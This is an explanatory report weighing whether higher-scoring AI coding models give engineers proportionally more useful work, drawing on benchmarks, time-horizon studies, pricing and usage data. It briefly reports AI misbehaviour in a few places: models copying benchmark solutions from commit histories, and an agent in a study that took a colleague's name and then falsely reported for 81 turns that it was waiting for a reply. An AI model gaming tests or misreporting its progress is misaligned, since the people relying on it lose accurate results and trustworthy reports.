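# Do better AI models give software engineers proportionally more useful work?

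## What the dispute is about and how it is measured

AI coding models are large language models that write and change software. Many engineers use them through a coding agent, which is a model that uses tools to read a project's files, edit the code and run the tests, repeating these steps until the task is done. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, context and instructions.

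AI companies release new models often. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, counted eight upgrades to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models between February and September 2026. Companies usually announce a model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks, and these scores keep rising. People who build software disagree about whether engineers finish correspondingly more useful work, meaning software that someone keeps, ships or uses rather than just writes.

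The good-enough argument is that once a model can handle an engineer's usual tasks, a stronger one adds little worth paying for. Others reply that stronger models continue to add useful work because weaker ones still fail at the hardest tasks. A third group thinks the bottleneck is now the people who must review and release the code, so models that write better code no longer speed up the whole process.

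### From request to release

A change to a program begins when a customer reports a bug or a manager asks for a feature. An engineer works out what the request requires, writes the code and tries it. On GitHub, a site that hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, the engineer then proposes the change as a pull request, a bundle of edits with a description. Automated checks build the software and run its tests. A colleague, or in an open-source project a maintainer, reads the edits, asks for corrections and merges the result into the project. The team then releases the new version to users, which can happen minutes or weeks after the merge.

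AI tools enter this chain at different points. Autocomplete works only in the writing step, proposing the next few lines as the engineer types. An interactive agent takes a described task, then writes and tests the code while the engineer watches and steers. An autonomous agent starts from the request, works unattended and returns a finished pull request, leaving the engineer to state the task well and judge the result. The more of the chain a tool covers, the more the result depends on the model, since nobody corrects its work line by line.

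The measured amount of useful work depends on the stage at which it is counted. Merged pull requests are a common choice because somebody accepted them, and researchers often report a merge rate, the share of pull requests accepted within a set time (seven days in Hua's case). The count is crude because a pull request can be anything from a spelling fix to a rebuilt payment system, and a developer who owns a project can merge work that nobody else has read.

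Most benchmarks check only whether code passes tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined pull requests that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of real GitHub issues. Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written them, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score and rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly, though the evidence for the slower rise is weaker. The gap partly reflects the set-up, because the agents could not revise their work after criticism as a human contributor would. The models are also old by now.

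### Four shapes

In an invented example, four models score 40, 50, 60 and 80 on a test, and an engineer using the weakest one finishes 20 useful changes a month.

| Relation between score and useful work | Score 40 | Score 50 | Score 60 | Score 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Diminishing | 20 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| Flat after a point | 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Jump at a threshold | 20 | 20 | 20 | 35 |

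In the proportional row, work rises by the same percentage as the score, so doubling the score doubles the output. With diminishing gains, every better model still helps, but each extra point adds less than the one before. The flat row describes an engineer whose tasks the model that scores 50 can already do. In the bottom row, output stays the same until a model can complete some kind of task from start to finish, such as a database migration that earlier models always failed partway through, and then output jumps.

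A study that compares only the models at 50 and 60 will find no gain in either the flat case or the threshold case, even though an employer should stop upgrading in the flat case and continue in the threshold case. To tell the two cases apart, a study needs a wide range of models and some tasks that the weaker ones cannot do.

### What a percentage is a percentage of

"Proportional" has meaning only relative to a measure, and the choice of measure greatly changes the answer. One measure is *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained code repositories, including tasks that could take a professional hours or days. For each problem, a model must write code that passes the tests for a new feature without breaking what already worked. The widely used models tested all scored below 45%.

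By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, its next model up. That 10.8-point difference means Fable 5 solved about 16% more tasks (10.8 divided by 69.2) and failed 35% fewer (20.0% instead of 30.8%).

Which figure matters depends on how the engineer divides time between checking results and repairing failures. If checking each result takes ten minutes and repairing each failure takes two hours, 100 tasks take about 78 hours of the engineer's time with the weaker model and about 57 with the stronger one, so the engineer gets through 38% more work per hour with the stronger model. If checking takes an hour per task instead, the totals are 162 and 140 hours and the gain is only 15%, although the benchmark scores are the same.

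The size of Fable 5's lead on SWE-Bench Pro is uncertain. Hua calculates a 95% confidence interval of about 6.4 to 15.2 points from the 731 tasks in the benchmark's public part. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true lead.

A more serious problem is that many of the tasks appear to be broken. In July 2026 OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, published an audit of the public set, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Its automated pipeline marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and its human reviewers marked 249. Some tests rejected correct code for differing in details the task never specified, while others accepted incomplete code. Fable 5 failed only about 146 tasks, so it must have passed at least fifty that the pipeline considered broken. It is unclear how much of its lead comes from such tasks. OpenAI had recommended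 the benchmark in February, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), but now withdrew the recommendation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, The Decoder reported.

The ratio between two models' scores can differ greatly from one benchmark to another. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the company's own figures for its cheaper SWE-2 and for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scores about 2% higher than SWE-2 on FrontierCode (50.9% against 50.0%) and about twice as high on Terminal-Bench 4 (55.8% against 27.3%). An easy test hides differences between models. On the public leaderboard *SvelteBench Visualization*, 31 models have a perfect score, including small, cheap ones, while Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 gets 93.3%. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026),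 Fable 5.1 scores 38.8% on a test that uses private company code but has only ten tasks.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that saying how much better one model is than another requires a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. No measure of AI capability has such a unit. Percentage comparisons also require a meaningful zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Strictly speaking, a proportional gain is therefore always relative to a particular test.

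### Time horizons

METR's time horizon tries to get round this by expressing difficulty in human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks that ranged from picking out a shell script in a list (three seconds) to writing a script that converts data between formats (56 minutes) and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code (eight hours). They ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

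log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α is the strength of the agent, and β is the rate at which success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, which equals 2^(α/β). In early 2025 the longest horizon was around 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a model's time horizon is not the time it spends working. Doubling the horizon also does not necessarily double output. Suppose the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. Raising the horizon from two hours to four would then raise the success rate from 89% to 94% on 15-minute tasks, from 50% to 67% on two-hour tasks, and from 11% to 20% on 16-hour tasks. The same improvement gives 6% more successes on the shortest of these tasks and 80%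 more on the longest, which is a good part of why an engineer with routine work and an engineer with hard work can report opposite things about a new model.

In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, a METR researcher wrote, "Doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation." An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

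Estimates of individual horizons are also very imprecise. Cotra (2026) quotes an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The trend is more robust. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

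METR added much longer tasks, and some open-ended ones, in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Models did less well on work without a checkable answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

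Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that horizons on real work are far shorter. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI, and Naam estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% reliability are 33 and 41 times as long as those data imply. He derives the METR-style figures from a different index, so the exact multiples are less trustworthy than the finding that horizons on real work are shorter.

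### Watching developers instead of tests

Benchmarks and time horizons don't measure engineers at work, and simply comparing the users of two models is weak evidence of which model is more useful. Hua points out that early adopters may be more experienced, which makes the new model look better, while developers who save their hardest tasks for the strongest model make it look worse.

A difference-in-differences comparison estimates the effect of an event by subtracting the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected group over the same period. If merged work falls by 6% among developers who lose a model and by 4% among developers who never used it, the estimated effect of losing the model is a drop of two percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, and it works best when the event has an outside cause, as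 when a US government directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026.

### The models in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch also gave these two and four other models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

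Cheaper models trail the leaders by some months. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 10 September Cognition released SWE-2, which it had built by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By Cognition's own figures, SWE-2 matched Fable 5 on the coding benchmarks FrontierCode and DeepSWE at a fraction of the price. The lag on those two tests was therefore about three months. It is plainly longer on Terminal-Bench 4, where SWE-2 scored less than half as much as Fable 5.1.

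## The case that a good-enough model is enough

Cheap coding models now match a leading model from about three months earlier on some tests. Breunig (2026), in *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch*, argues that the newest model often adds too little to an engineer's ordinary work to justify its price. Programmers used to talk of a "free lunch" because faster processors sped up slow programs without anyone rewriting them. Breunig thinks AI models worked the same way until Anthropic released Fable 5. Until then, improving a harness was hardly worth the trouble, since the next model would arrive at the same price or less and make up for the harness's faults. Fable 5 was far better, but it was so expensive, and cheaper models were good enough for so much of the code, that Breunig began choosing a model for each piece of work.

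Breunig often works out a design in conversation with Fable 5, then hands a brief to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM 5.2 costs about a ninth as much as Fable 5. Breunig says it may also be a ninth as good on some kinds of tasks, but finds it more than good enough for most rote coding, especially with good context.

Some people objected that falling prices will eventually send everyone back to the largest models. Breunig replies that smaller models will get cheaper too, and that better harnesses will help them keep up. Even if the ratio between the two prices stays the same, it may matter less as both fall. Choosing the cheaper model saves eight dollars when the prices are nine dollars and one dollar, but only eight cents when they are nine cents and one cent, and few engineers would think about eight cents.

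### Routine tasks, waiting and the bill

Many of the tasks engineers give a model are small, such as renaming a variable or writing a test for a function that already works. If a cheap model gets such a task right, a stronger one has nothing left to improve. The time-horizon arithmetic also supports this, since a longer horizon adds little on tasks this short.

*Dear Engineers* (2026), a company engineering blog post written in the voice of an AI assistant called Agent Ubuntu, complains about how engineers spend their credits for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Each engineer gets 1,900 credits a month, and more than one in ten seemed to have used them up within five working days. Much of the spending appeared to go on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the most expensive models available, while much of the work was bug fixing, code completion, tests and documentation. The post does not show which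 model did which task, so some engineers may have kept Opus for the harder bugs. It also reports no trial of a cheaper model on the same work.

Strong models can also be slow, especially at the settings that make them strongest. In *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, Dubach says he used to choose the highest reasoning setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by habit, then moved down to the High setting in a faster mode. Going from High to Max raises Sol's score from 57 to 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which covers much besides coding. It also raises the cost of each test task from $0.43 to $0.95 and the working time for the whole test from about 88 hours to about 270. At Max, Sol thinks for about 146 seconds before it writes anything, long enough for an engineer to start something else and lose track of the first task. Dubach also tried a mode that splits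 a job among several agents, but the agents sometimes enlarged the plan and kept checking each other's work instead of finishing.

Dubach concludes that the strongest setting can make a person less productive, though the figures measure waiting time rather than finished work. Sol at High was still one of the strongest models available, so this supports using a faster setting rather than a weaker model. When Dubach tried the cheaper Kimi K3, the low price did not make up for the extra retries and the tasks it failed to finish.

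*Vibing Drupal* describes how cost led Rockowitz, who builds software on Drupal, a system for running websites, to try cheaper models. Rockowitz had used up a month's allowance of Copilot credits, worth about $100, with a fifth of it going on one two-hour session trying to fix work that had gone wrong. After OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by 80%, Rockowitz had Luna and the mid-priced Terra plan the same minor improvement. The plans were almost identical, except that Luna put one database function's parameters in the wrong order. Luna cost a tenth as much as Terra.

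Rockowitz now recommends starting with the cheapest model. If it fails, the engineer asks it to summarise the task and pastes the summary into a new session with a stronger model. The cheap model still has to be reliable enough to use, however. Rockowitz gave up on Google's Gemini after one experiment because it invented methods that did not exist.

In June Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecast that by 2028 AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary. It advises companies to break work into small tasks and send them to small models, switching only when a task needs a larger one, which is a form of routing. In August Gartner (2026) forecast that the cost of running each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028. It reasons that cheaper tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, encourage people to build longer and more complex workflows. Gartner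 sells advice on this problem, and its June announcement gives no calculation for its figure.

Bills have grown in places. *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Between early January and late November 2026, the average price of a token fell 84%, yet spending rose 8.4-fold because customers used 52 times as many paid tokens. Some of that growth must come from new customers, so the figures don't show how any one engineer's bill changed.

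Spending is also very uneven. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, to show that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October. Among the top 1% of firms, the median was about $10,200 per employee that month, or roughly $122,000 a year. A few firms therefore already spend something like a developer's salary on AI for each employee, while the typical firm spends very little.

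### A weak claim and a strong one

People often confuse the claim that a cheaper model suffices for routine tasks with the stronger claim that an engineer's total useful work stops rising as models improve. The first can be true even if the second is false.

Suppose an engineer has ten tasks in a week. Eight are routine and take an hour each with any decent model. The other two are hard and take 16 hours each, because the cheap model doesn't help with them. A stronger model doesn't speed up the routine tasks but halves the time for the hard ones, so the same work takes 24 hours instead of 40. The engineer gets through 67% more work per hour, even though the stronger model made no difference to 80% of the tasks. The strong claim that a good-enough model is enough therefore needs a further premise, such as that the engineer has no hard tasks or that the time saved is lost waiting for review.

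Many people who favour the strongest models accept the weak claim. OpenAI, which sells some of those models, markets Luna for everyday work and reserves Sol for what it calls "ambitious agentic work". On the other side, Agent Ubuntu would still use premium models for architecture decisions, large refactorings and risky debugging. The two sides disagree mostly about how much of an engineer's work is hard.

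Fewer writers defend the strong claim outright. Hua comes close, based on merge rates, in the title *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. Tunguz (2026) argues in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (SOTA means "state of the art") that much cheaper models already perform well enough and that each new leading model should win less business than the last. But Tunguz, an investor, says the best model is worth its price for software architecture and security design, which make up a good deal of senior engineers' work. Willison (2026) describes an extreme case, the game company Spawn, which spends more than $3 million a month on tokens for agents that build its product. Its founder says that Fable 5 made this much autonomy possible and that Opus 5.5 falls short.

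### What a cheaper model gives up

Cursor, the maker of a code editor, built its Composer 2.5 model by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, using a simulation of Cursor's own harness. The DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, against 65 for GPT-5.5 and 67 for Claude Opus 4.7, both at very high reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, against $4.14 for Opus 4.7, and took 6.7 minutes per task, against 17.7 minutes for the newer Opus 4.8 at its highest setting.

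Paying nine times as much for four more points looks like a poor bargain, at least if failures are easy to repair. However, one of the three tests in that index came from SWE-Bench Pro, which Artificial Analysis has since dropped. Composer 2.5 ranked first on that test, so the real gap may be wider than four points.

Price differences have also opened up among the strongest models. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis found that Google's new model did about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. This isn't evidence that a weaker model would have been enough, because Neon ranked third overall in the firm's tests.

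In Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz advises teams to look for the "minimal viable model", the least expensive one that meets their requirements. He recommends that they set those requirements, including how much failure they can tolerate, before testing the candidates on their own tasks in their own set-up.

Mastykarz compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model, on upgrades of existing software. One upgrade moved a project from version 8 to version 25 of the Java Development Kit, and the others updated SPFx, Microsoft's toolkit for extending SharePoint sites. Each model ran five times in each set-up. A skill is a package of written guidance that an agent loads for a particular kind of job.

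| Upgrade | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Java 8 to 25, no added skill | 76% at $1.68 | 93% at $8.59 |
| Java 8 to 25, with a migration skill | 97% at $12.71 | 93% at $67.33 |
| SPFx to 1.22.0, with a command-line instruction | 98% at $1.03 | 98% at $2.49 |
| SPFx 1.21.1 to 1.22.2, with a skill | 98% at $0.92 | 99% at $5.14 |

On the SPFx upgrades, the stronger model cost two to six times as much for a gain of a point or less, and five runs are too few to establish whether a one-point difference is real. The Java results support the good-enough view less well. Good guidance, supplied as a skill, lifted Sonnet from well behind Astra to slightly ahead, much as Breunig would predict, but it also multiplied Sonnet's cost by more than seven, making it more expensive than Astra without the skill. Astra without the skill would be the cheapest choice for a team that needs 90%,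 but a team that needs 95% would have to use Sonnet with the skill.

Microsoft's advice also allows for a single default model. If several models perform almost equally, using one of them everywhere can be worth an extra two cents per task because developers have one less decision to make.

### What developers buy

In October 2026 The Information ran the headline *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, a view that was common by then. The public usage data partly support it. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Low prices alone cannot explain the change, because Tunguz (2025) noted that open models had held a steady 22–25% of use on OpenRouter over the previous year despite costing 10 to 100 times less. Developers moved once open models became good enough to run agents,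 as we would expect if there were a quality threshold.

Closed models, which customers can use only through their makers or licensed hosts, still took nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. The gap between usage and spending is wider in coding. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers traffic through the company's own gateway to AI models. In July, China's DeepSeek handled nearly a third of coding tokens there, while Anthropic took more than four-fifths of the money. Customers can switch models on the gateway by changing one line of code, so those who paid Anthropic's prices were not locked in.

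Token counts are a poor measure of work. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, and in October 99% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter were input of this kind. A cheap model that takes unnecessary steps and retries therefore adds more tokens to the count than an expensive one that finishes quickly. Tunguz adds that OpenRouter's data omit traffic sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which accounts for much of the use of leading models.

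*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) shows how easily usage data can mislead. The title refers to the business scholar Clayton Christensen's idea that a market leader overshoots when its product improves beyond what mainstream customers can use, after which they choose on price or convenience. Over roughly six weeks, about 80% of the tokens that Selland tracked on OpenRouter went to models that charge less than $1 per million input tokens. Volume in the most expensive group, at $5 and up, fell 34% while the whole market grew 68%, but the fall came from one company cutting the price of one model, which moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of the group. With that price held constant, the group's volume rose 2%.

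Selland concludes that usage data cannot settle whether models are already more capable than buyers need, because the data show how much capability buyers chose, not how much their work required. Companies may overpay out of caution, since choosing the expensive option is unlikely to get anyone fired.

Fable 5 is the clearest case of buyers holding back. A month after its release, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which concluded that "more performance is not worth the price tag". That conclusion is about value for money and doesn't show whether Fable 5 users finished more work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Willison places in the same class as Fable 5, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens at half the price per token, so some buyers were choosing a cheaper strong model over a more expensive one.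 Breunig adds that Anthropic's access controls and data-retention rules made some companies wary of Fable 5 for reasons unrelated to how well it codes.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that by September some companies said they had set defaults to reduce their staff's use of top models, because standard models performed well at a lower price. Top models' share of tokens had fallen to 45% from an August peak of 53%, though it was still higher than at the start of July.

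### Last year's frontier

The main objection to the good-enough argument is that the set of routine tasks keeps growing. Agent Ubuntu, who wants engineers to use smaller models, recalls that two years earlier they asked an assistant for a small method or a better variable name. They now ask for refactoring, test generation and help with architecture. A model that was good enough for the earlier requests would be a poor choice for these.

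Tunguz's own figures support the reply. The best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 37 to 63 between November 2025 and August 2026. The six models that processed most of the tokens in Tunguz's August sample reached about 77% of the best score, or roughly 48 points, at a fortieth of Fable 5's price. That is nearly a third above the best score nine months earlier. An engineer who decided in November 2025 that the leading model was good enough, and stayed with it, would by August have been using a model that scored well below those chosen by developers shopping on price. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of July's tokens went to models that had not been there six months before.

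Many of the moves to newer models are consistent with the good-enough view, since developers may have switched because the newer models cost no more, whether or not they needed better ones. But that explanation does not fit every move. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and in July they became the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of spending on Vercel's gateway. Some customers of open-weight models were evidently willing to pay for a better one.

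Defenders of this view can also say that nobody has to buy the best model now, because a cheap one will do much the same a few months later. This is sensible purchasing advice, and it fits Microsoft's warning that a team's choice of model "has an expiration date". But defenders who say this give up the stronger claim that better models don't increase useful work. If an engineer gains by moving to a better cheap model every few months, then better models do increase useful work, with a delay.

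Selland proposes a more direct test, in which researchers run real business tasks on every model, from the strongest down, to find the cheapest that meets a standard published in advance for each task. This would show whether a cheaper model suffices for those tasks, but not whether total useful work has stopped rising, because companies already give those tasks to models and may give a stronger model new ones.

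## The case that stronger models keep paying

People who pay for the strongest models do so mainly to save their own time and to run long jobs, in which an agent takes hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. They argue that small errors add up over a long run, that a reliable enough model lets engineers drop intermediate checks, and that the engineer's time lost to a failed attempt costs more than a cheaper model saves in tokens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, goes further and claims that the value of AI grows faster than its capability.

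### Small errors over long runs

To fix a bug, a coding agent may take a hundred or more steps, such as opening a file or running a test. Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the job. The agent then finishes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 100-step job | 300-step job | Length of job that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
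| 99% | 37% | 5% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 22% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 74% | 693 steps |

Halving an agent's error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of job it has a 50% chance of finishing. As with a longer time horizon, the gain grows with job length. The better agent completes 5% more 10-step jobs and about four and a half times as many 300-step jobs.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to METR's time-horizon data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Each agent's 50% time horizon would then be its half-life.

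METR's data did not quite fit a constant failure rate, under which the tasks an agent finishes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it finishes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that they were a sixth to a quarter as long.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and for every model the rate fell as the task went on. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets how long a task the agent can handle and k is below 1 if the failure rate falls. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6. Newer models had a lower failure rate at every point in a task, but the rate declined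 in much the same way. If that is right, stronger models are even more useful than the constant-rate formula implies, because halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the length an agent can handle by 2^(1/k), or about 3.2.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve cannot reveal what happens inside a task. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, the average failure rate starts at 5.5%. After 20 minutes, most of the hard runs have failed, so the surviving runs are mostly easy ones and the average has dropped to about 2.2%, even though the failure rate for each kind of task has stayed the same.

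Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao calculates that another researcher's figures for METR's repeated runs imply a k of about 1.6, which means the failure rate rises as a task goes on. Halving the failure rate would then let an agent finish jobs only about 1.5 times as long. But this calculation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's own experiments contradict that. In four experiments with two open-weight models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the effect.

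A lower error rate lets an agent work for longer, but the data don't show whether halving that rate makes the jobs it can do 1.5, 2 or 3 times as long.

### When somebody catches the error

In the formula, any mistake also makes the whole task fail, but compilers and tests expose many of a coding agent's mistakes in time for it to correct them. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing websites and editing documents and spreadsheets in *When to Intervene?*. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps.

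Stronger models recovered from their errors more often. On tasks where all three of the models compared made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. If both models went wrong on 1% of steps and only uncorrected errors were fatal, the older model would have a 50% chance of finishing a 123-step job, and the newer one would have the same chance of finishing a 194-step job. Small models may do much worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps, though on different tasks.

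Recovering from only some errors did not help much. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60% of jobs when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none. Some of the difference probably arises because agents recover from errors more easily on easy jobs.

Errors that agents miss can last a long time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent working in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the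 record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents do act on such evidence.

Checks outside the model can substitute for a stronger model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a fresh agent, collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and made no errors.

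Voting works because the chance of selecting a wrong answer falls very fast as the required lead grows. If a model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). If each vote is right 99% of the time and the required lead is four, the million-move job succeeds about 99% of the time, compared with effectively zero without voting. Meyerson and colleagues therefore advise choosing the model with the lowest ratio of cost to success rate. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors in their tests, but GPT-4.1 mini would finish the job far more cheaply.

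Software rarely divides so neatly. Every agent in the experiment had the winning strategy in its instructions, and each move had one right answer, so the system could count identical votes. Two coding agents can write different but equally correct versions of a function, so their answers would seldom match. Voting also works only if errors vary from run to run. Two runs over the same 10,000 sample moves never went wrong on the same move, but coding agents often fail repeatedly on the same task. A cheap model can replace a stronger one where a program can verify each small step. The compounding argument is strongest for work without such checks, like a long refactoring whose mistakes appear only when the pieces are combined.

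### When a check disappears

A lower error rate can also change how people organise the work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps that a person or an AI can perform. A worker must check the result of any step the AI does alone, but when the AI does several consecutive steps, called a chain, the worker checks only the last. For example, a data scientist might let an AI fetch the data, build the analysis and draft the report, then check only the report.

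A chain is more likely to fail, because every step in it has to succeed. If checking the last step takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the worker repeats the whole chain until it works and spends an expected time of

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … )

One of the paper's examples has a hard step that takes a person 6 units of time and an easy step that takes 8. Checking the AI's work takes 3.5 units for the hard step and 4 for the easy one. The AI succeeds with probability α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard one, where α is the AI's quality. The table gives the results of the paper's cost formulas at six values of α.

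| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Person does both steps | 14.0 |
| 0.60 | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | AI does the easy step | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | AI does both, with one check | 4.5 |

Raising α from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the worker's hourly output by 5%. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 41%, because at about 0.92 the chain becomes worthwhile and the worker stops doing the hard step. Successive improvements bring smaller gains until α reaches such a threshold, where the gains jump.

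A chain can lower costs even if the AI is unreliable at one step. In another of the paper's examples, the AI gets the middle of three steps right only 30% of the time and the other two at least 90% of the time. Assigning each step separately to the worker or the AI, whichever is cheaper, costs 35.4 units. Having the AI do all three in a chain costs 15.6, even though it needs about four attempts on average, because the worker never has to do the middle step or the expensive one before it.

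The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit the AI and two that don't. If the steps alternate, the AI isn't worth using and the job costs 28 units. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI does both and the cost falls to about 24. Two engineers with the same tasks could therefore gain different amounts from the same model if, say, one has to get a colleague's approval between steps.

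Some evidence suggests that people already use AI for chains of consecutive steps. Demirer and colleagues combined data on how people use Claude with descriptions of occupations and business processes. They found that AI-performed steps occur in unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance, and that similar steps in different workflows are more likely to go to AI when the neighbouring steps do. A language model generated the order of steps for the occupational data, though the researchers also used processes that practitioners had put in order. The results don't measure whether output jumps when a better model arrives.

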